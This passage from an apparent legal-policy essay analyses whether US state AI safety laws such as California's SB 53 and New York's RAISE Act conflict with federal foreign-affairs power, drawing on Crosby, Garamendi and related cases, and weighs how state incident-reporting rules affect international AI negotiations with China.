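California has gone further on climate change. It linked its market in carbon permits with Quebec's, so that a company in either place could use permits from the other. The first Trump administration sued over the agreement in 2019. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that it was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, partly because California remained free to leave. The judge later rejected a claim that the agreement intruded on foreign affairs. The government dropped its appeal after President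 Biden took office, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning.

By analogy, California could probably agree with Britain to share testing methods or pay jointly for evaluators. Sharing confidential incident reports would be harder. SB 53 lists the state and federal bodies that may receive the reports. The list does not include foreign governments, so the legislature would probably have to add them. A court would also look more closely at an arrangement that involved national security.

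A state law can also fail without any agreement if it obstructs the country's foreign policy. Two Supreme Court cases set out when:

- In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions three months after Massachusetts acted, and had let the president adjust them. The state's fixed penalties left the president with less to bargain with.
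- In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Many Holocaust victims' families had never received payment. The president had agreed with Germany to handle claims through a voluntary fund, and five justices found that California's threats interfered with that policy.

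*Garamendi* is the more worrying case for SB 53, because it also involved a state duty to disclose information and a president who preferred voluntary cooperation. But President Clinton had made an agreement with a foreign government, while the White House accord on AI is between the president and American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court described the president's power in cases like *Garamendi* as narrow and based on a long practice of settling claims against foreign countries. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court had also let California keep a tax method that foreign governments and the executive branch had opposed, holding that executive statements without the force of law were not enough to invalidate it.

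A state would run a much greater risk if it singled out a country. A law penalizing any developer with a Chinese research partner would resemble the Massachusetts law, particularly if Congress had given the president control over sanctions on the same partners.

### Could New York adopt a European rule?

New York would not need an agreement with the EU, or Congress's consent under the Compact Clause, to require large developers to report stolen weights within five days, as the European code does, because it would be making its own law. The rule would apply equally to American and foreign companies, and no federal policy currently forbids such reports. New York's office might be able to adopt the rule under the existing RAISE Act.

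New York should copy the European code's wording into its own law instead of requiring companies to follow "the European code as amended". Otherwise, officials in Brussels could change New York law, and state courts might find that the legislature had delegated its power improperly. New York would, however, have to update its copy itself.

A state law that copied the code's duty to keep a model off the market when its risks are unacceptable would still raise the same Commerce Clause questions as any other state rule on releases. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also preempt New York's five-day deadline, but replace it with a stricter 72-hour one.

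### Do state laws weaken American negotiators?

The White House argues that AI development affects foreign policy and so is not a matter for states. There is a good case for this view. If the president offered China a common limit on training, China would want to know that American developers would follow that limit and no other. If a state had already imposed a limit, the president would have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of lost leverage in *Crosby*.

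This objection has little force against the laws that states have passed. Having to publish a safety framework does not slow a company down much, so the president could hardly have traded that requirement for a Chinese concession. Foreign governments also know that Congress can override state law. They are used to negotiating with federations, which is why treaties have federal clauses.

State laws can help negotiators, at least on incident alerts. A country that promises to warn others about AI incidents needs a way to learn of them. Federal law does not yet provide one for frontier AI, but California's law does, and the state can pass its reports to the federal government. American negotiators could offer the states' shared definition of an incident as a first draft, and cite the gap over stolen weights as a problem for other countries to avoid.

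Less than a year of experience with one state's law is too little to call this a tested model. State experience is even less useful for pacing, because no state has tried to verify a limit on training, either at home or in China.

Federal policy may be a bigger obstacle to international agreement than state law. According to Representative Trahan's office, the June draft of the federal AI bill would have had federal officials form coalitions on technical standards with like-minded governments, but it excluded China unless the US trade representative certified that China followed world trade rules. Such a coalition could make test results comparable between the United States, Britain and Japan, but it could not control the pace of frontier AI development while China remained outside.

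If the United States and China agreed on a limit on AI training, a stricter state limit could force American developers to stop while Chinese developers continued, and American support for the agreement could collapse. Congress could prevent this when it approved the agreement by preempting state limits on training from the day the agreement took effect, while leaving the states' reporting rules in place.
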